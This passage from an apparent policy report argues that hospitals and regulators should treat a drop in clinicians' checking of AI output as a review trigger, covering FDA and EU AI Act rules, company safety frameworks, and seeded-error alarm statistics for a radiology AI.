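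A manufacturer can avoid repeated submissions by getting FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan, which lists the intended changes, the tests each one must pass, and the benefits and risks. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) includes better performance from retraining on new data among the changes that may be suitable. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), a change still needs a new submission if it isn't in the plan or can't meet the plan's methods and criteria. The guidance isn't binding, but the exemption for planned changes is based in law. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the exemption applies to an approved device only if the device remains safe and effective.

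In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, software sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer's plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the share of unstable patients detected stays within a set margin of the original. If the retrained version passes, no new submission is needed. If it can also predict instability before it begins, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this, FDA requires a new submission. That makes sense because an earlier warning lets staff do different things, but fewer false alarms can also change what nurses do.

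Suppose 1,000 patients a year become unstable. The old software misses 100 of them, and nurses notice 40 of those on their rounds. Nurses also respond too late to 90 of the 900 genuine alarms because so many other alarms are false. In total, 150 patients don't get help in time. The retrained software misses 130 patients, which is within the margin, and nurses notice only 26 of them because they now trust the software when it raises no alarm. But they respond too late to only 35 of the 870 genuine alarms, so the total falls to 139. If they had responded too late to 50, the total would have risen to 154, and a test of the software alone couldn't have distinguished the two outcomes.

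An appendix to the guidance suggests questions that could lead a manufacturer to look at reliance. They include whether people need to use the device during testing, how the company will track misdiagnoses that don't count as adverse events, and when it will return devices to an earlier version. FDA doesn't expect every manufacturer to answer all of them. It also recommends telling users how an update has changed performance. Users need that information, but the manufacturer should test how the wording affects the way users check the device's output.

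FDA has since shown more interest in reliance. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) named user behaviour among the factors that may affect how AI devices perform in practice. It asked what triggers more intensive evaluation and how patterns of use affect performance over time, but explicitly did not propose any policy. In August, FDA (2026) invited comments on generative AI devices, including how to monitor them after sale. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that FDA aims to finalise its guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime, which has been a draft since January 2025, in the 2027 fiscal year.

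### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes extra duties for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. The provider, usually the developer, must show that a system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, and must repeat this conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*. Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

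A planned accuracy gain wouldn't require a new assessment, but an unplanned one might if it affected compliance. Since human oversight is one of the requirements, a lawyer could argue that an update that led radiologists to stop checking had affected compliance. But if radiologists stop checking without any update, there is no modification to assess.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that enables the people overseeing them to "remain aware" of automation bias, a possible tendency to over-rely on the output. Awareness is weak protection, as the trial of physicians trained to use AI in Pakistan showed. The article also sets no level of overreliance at which anyone must act.

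The Act's monitoring duties come closer to a reliance trigger. Under Article 72, providers must collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale and evaluate whether the systems still comply. Under Article 26, an organisation using a high-risk system must monitor it. If the organisation has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. A hospital that found its radiologists accepting 95 per cent of B's errors might therefore have to suspend B and report the risk. But the Act doesn't require the hospital to measure that share, so it might never discover the problem.

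An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Under Article 111, most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin will come under them only if their design changes significantly. A change in users' behaviour wouldn't bring an older system under the Act.

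### AI companies' own rules

The largest AI companies have safety frameworks with capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a company must add protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model that got better at summarising patients' records wouldn't cross any of these thresholds, even if many doctors came to rely on its summaries and stopped reading the originals.

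Some company rules do take use into account. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI speeding up AI research, which depends partly on how staff use the models. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, the company said it had met this threshold because of its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Anthropic also considered human oversight when it rated the risk of Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a required review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. A change of use can therefore trigger a review even if the model stays the same.

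| Rule | Does an accuracy gain alone start a review? | Does a change in users' behaviour alone start one? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on software changes | Yes, if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | No |
| FDA change control plan | No new submission if the gain follows the plan | No, though the manufacturer can choose to monitor it |
| EU AI Act, once the duties apply | Only if the gain was unplanned and affects compliance or purpose | No new assessment, but a known risk may require action |
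| Company capability thresholds | Only if the model also gains a dangerous ability | Usually not |

Under the US rules, version B might get one review when it is released, or none if the vendor had a plan. If the share of B's errors that go uncaught later rose from 30 to 95 per cent, the number reaching patients would rise from 150 to 475 a year without any change to the software.

### Why reliance should be a trigger

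A reliance trigger would let the hospital notice such a rise much sooner than incident reports would. If staff eventually report one in 50 uncaught errors, the hospital would receive about three reports a year when 30 per cent of errors go uncaught and about six when 60 per cent do. It could need years of reports to be confident that anything had changed, but with seeded errors it could find out in a month or two.

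With a working alarm, the hospital could also install good updates earlier. A small department may take months to collect the 191 or more of B's errors needed for a conclusive trial. If B would reduce wrong decisions from 480 to 398 a year, each month of delay means about seven more wrong decisions. The hospital could instead install B after a smaller trial and correct the decision if the alarm showed that checking had fallen too far.

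### Objections to reliance triggers

Reliance is hard to measure. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a language model's output can be partly right, and that some questions, such as what to do about a relationship, have no agreed right answer. This is a good reason not to have one reliance trigger for every use of AI. But reliance can be measured in some medical uses, because doctors can often confirm later whether a scan was read correctly, and a hospital can plant a specific wrong dose in a summary to see whether staff notice it. For open-ended advice, the organisation may have to depend on the other triggers.

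A manager who wants to avoid a review could also cheat by choosing obvious errors, or radiologists could warn each other when one appears. To make this harder, someone outside the department can choose the errors from B's real mistakes, and experts can occasionally re-read ordinary scans. If radiologists accepted 10 of 40 seeded errors but 14 of 20 real ones, the hospital would know that the seeded errors were too easy or too recognisable. These steps wouldn't stop all cheating, but people can also game benchmark scores, and incident counts fall when staff stop reporting.

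Workers may reasonably object to being watched. A seeded error requires only a record of whether the radiologist accepted it, so the hospital doesn't need to track eye movements or time every click. The assessor can report the department's total without names. Named results would also be misleading. If ten radiologists each get four seeded errors a month and normally accept 30 per cent of them, each has a 0.8 per cent chance of accepting all four in a given month. Someone in the department would do so about once a year by chance alone.

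However, if results are anonymous and two radiologists have stopped checking while eight are careful, the total may look fine even though the patients of those two get little protection. The hospital could privately give each radiologist her own results and offer help. That is probably the best compromise, but some of those who most need help may not ask for it.

Regulators deal mostly with developers, but people's checking changes where the system is used. The vendor of B may know B's accuracy on thousands of scans without knowing whether anyone looks at them. A purchase contract could require hospitals to send the vendor their monthly totals and require the vendor to investigate a general rise. Twenty small hospitals that each seeded ten errors a month would together produce 200 results a month. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that organisations using the same AI can share its vulnerabilities,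 so pooled results could reveal a problem that each hospital had thought was local. Each hospital would still need its own figures, because a good average could hide one bad department.

The most serious objection to a reliance trigger is that it may penalise people for trusting a better system. If B makes half as many errors, it is often sensible to check it less. An alarm that sounds whenever checking falls would push radiologists towards needless checks and wrong overrides. The best reply is that the alarm should only start a review, and that the hospital should set its threshold by the harm, not by how much people used to check. Setting that threshold is hard because a month of seeded errors gives only a rough estimate of the harm.

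### An alarm for version B

Suppose the hospital seeds 40 errors a month among B's outputs, which is close to the 500 a year it considered as a way to keep people alert. The alarm sounds if the radiologists accept 18 or more of them. If each seeded error has the same chance *p* of getting through, and the results don't affect each other, then

*chance of an alarm = sum, for k from 18 to 40, of C(40, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(40 − k)*

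Here *k* is the number of seeded errors the radiologists accept, and *C(40, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* errors out of 40.

| True uncaught share | Chance of an alarm in one month |
|---|---|
| 30% | 3% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 50% | 79% |
| 60% | 98% |
| 70% | more than 99.9% |

The alarm rarely sounds if radiologists check B as carefully as they checked A, and it nearly always sounds if they reach the break-even point. But at 50 per cent it would sound in about four months out of five, even though B would let through 250 errors a year compared with A's 300. The alarm would then keep sounding while patients were better off, as predicted in the last objection.

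After the first alarm, the hospital could find out where the share of uncaught errors has settled. If a review concludes that 50 per cent is acceptable, the hospital needs a new threshold that separates 50 from 60 per cent, and 40 seeded errors are too few to do this. It could instead pool 200 seeded errors over five months and sound the alarm if 112 or more go uncaught. This would give about a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if the true share is 50 per cent, and about an 89 per cent chance of detection if it is 60 per cent. However, a rise could go unnoticed for months.

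Repeated testing also makes a false alarm more likely. A 3 per cent chance each month becomes a 32 per cent chance of at least one in a year. If fifty departments used the same alarm, one or two would get a false alarm in a typical month. After several reviews that uncover no problems, staff may stop taking alarms seriously, as people do with tornado sirens.

A second batch of 40 solves most of this problem. If the hospital holds a full review only after two alarms in a row, the chance of a false review in any given pair of months is about 0.1 per cent. At the break-even point, the chance that both months produce an alarm is still 96 per cent. The second batch delays the review by a month, so the hospital should skip it if the first result is extreme, such as 30 out of 40.

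Smaller departments have a harder choice. With ten seeded errors a month and an alarm set at five, the chance of a false alarm is 15 per cent in any month and 86 per cent over a year, yet the alarm has only an 83 per cent chance of going off at the break-even point. Seeding more errors would take too much of a small department's time, so the department would do better to combine its results over several months or pool them with those of similar departments.

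A change in who is working can also set off the alarm. Suppose ten radiologists accept 30 per cent of seeded errors on average, but two of them accept only 10 per cent. If those two go on holiday for a month, the average for the other eight is 35 per cent, and the chance of an alarm rises from 3 to 12 per cent although nobody's habits have changed. The assessor should therefore check the rota before asking the department for an explanation.

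Seeded errors that are easier to catch than B's real ones cause the opposite problem. If radiologists accept 60 per cent of real errors but only 45 per cent of seeded ones, the chance of the alarm sounding in a month falls from 98 per cent to 56 per cent. Lowering the threshold would help, but the hospital can't work out how far to lower it unless experts re-read enough real scans to compare the two kinds of error.

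### Combining four triggers

The hospital could use four triggers together, because no single one covers every way that B could become riskier. Each trigger would have a named person responsible for it.

| Trigger | What starts a review | Who watches | What the review must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark change | The error rate is at least a quarter lower than at the last full review, or a release makes a new kind of error | The vendor reports it, and the assessor runs the new version on old scans | Recalculate the break-even, compare the errors of the two versions and test the new ones with radiologists |
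| Change of use | B gets new kinds of scans or a new scanner, warns earlier, gets less human time per scan or starts acting without a decision | The manager proposing the change | Assess the new use before it starts |
| Reliance measure | Two alarms in a row, or one extreme result | Someone outside the department | Check the sample, measure wrong overrides and find out why checking fell |
| Incident | Serious harm, a near miss, or several similar errors | The patient-safety office | Limit the affected use, look for the same error elsewhere and test the correction |

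The figure of a quarter is a judgement. A hospital where radiologists catch nearly all the errors should choose a smaller one because it has more to lose. The benchmark trigger should also cover a rise in the error rate, although that is the change a vendor's ordinary testing is most likely to catch.

Patients should be able to report incidents too. In *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, Nord-Bronzyk, Ng and colleagues (2026) ask whether patients' input should be only advisory or able to trigger a mandatory review, and want official guidelines to decide this. For B, a credible complaint of a missed disease should be enough for the safety office to look at the case. A full review after every complaint would be excessive, since radiologists also missed diseases before the hospital had AI.

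### Testing the combined rule

Suppose B's vendor had improved version A over three releases, cutting the error rate from 10 per cent to 9, then 8, then 7. Each release makes 10 to 13 per cent fewer errors than the one before, so a hospital that compared each release only with the last would never hold a review. If the hospital instead compares each release with the version it last fully reviewed, the third makes 30 per cent fewer errors and meets the benchmark trigger. By then, on the straight-line example from earlier, the first two releases would have let 342 and 368 errors through, compared with 300 under A. The reliance alarm would have about a 23 per cent chance of sounding each month under the first release and 61 per cent under the second, so the rule would probably catch the problem before the third release, but not immediately.

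The change-of-use trigger would apply to the software release that began filing "clear" scans overnight, even if B's accuracy stayed the same, and to the manager's decision to book 20 scans an hour instead of 10. These decisions are easy to miss because the person making them may think of them as scheduling or convenience. On its form for changing rotas or software settings, the hospital could ask whether anyone will have less time or opportunity to reject B's answer. Utah's pilot avoids this problem by setting in advance when physicians will check less.

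The Tempe crash shows why someone has to be responsible for each trigger. A change-of-use rule would have required a review when Uber went from two operators per car to one. Uber's recordings of its operators could also have been used to measure reliance, but only if someone had watched the recordings and had the authority to stop the tests.

The errors that Waymo's cars made at the construction closure would fall under the incident trigger because they were so similar. The cars have no driver whose reliance Waymo could measure. Deciding when to review an automated system therefore depends more on the other triggers, and on records of how the system behaves in unfamiliar situations.

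The rule would miss a gradual loss of skill if radiologists caught the seeded errors but could no longer read a scan alone. A poor result in the regular test with the AI switched off should therefore count as a reliance alarm. All four triggers could also miss a disease that neither B nor the radiologists recognise. Nobody would seed that error or report it, and the benchmark's answers might contain the same mistake. At least once a year, the hospital needs to audit a random sample of patients by following them to find out who became ill later.

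### What happens after an alarm

A review should start with the figures that triggered it, then repeat the full calculation. If radiologists accept 60 per cent of B's errors and wrongly override 0.5 per cent of its right answers, the hospital makes about 348 wrong decisions a year, compared with 480 under A. The review would have been justified, but B would still be better by that count. Whether to keep B as it is would depend on how much worse a missed cancer is than a needless recall.

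The review could also find that checking fell because the department is short of staff, which calls for more time on the rota, or because the vendor announced that B was "nearly perfect", which the vendor should correct. If the radiologists have good reason to check less, the hospital can change the threshold or automate some of the scans. It should record its reasons so that the next reviewer can tell a considered decision from a habit of raising the threshold after each alarm.

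FDA suggests that manufacturers consider planning for a return to an earlier version, but returning to version A wouldn't restore the radiologists' earlier checking habits. If they kept accepting 70 per cent of errors, A's 1,000 errors would lead to 700 uncaught ones a year, twice as many as B's 350. Returning to A would reduce the number of uncaught errors only if the radiologists accepted fewer than 35 per cent of A's errors. Unless B itself has a dangerous fault, the hospital should first restore checking with B still installed, starting with second readings of the most doubtful scans. If it must return to A, it should tell the radiologists that A is wrong twice as often as B, and give them fewer scans an hour until the seeded errors show that they are catching A's mistakes again.
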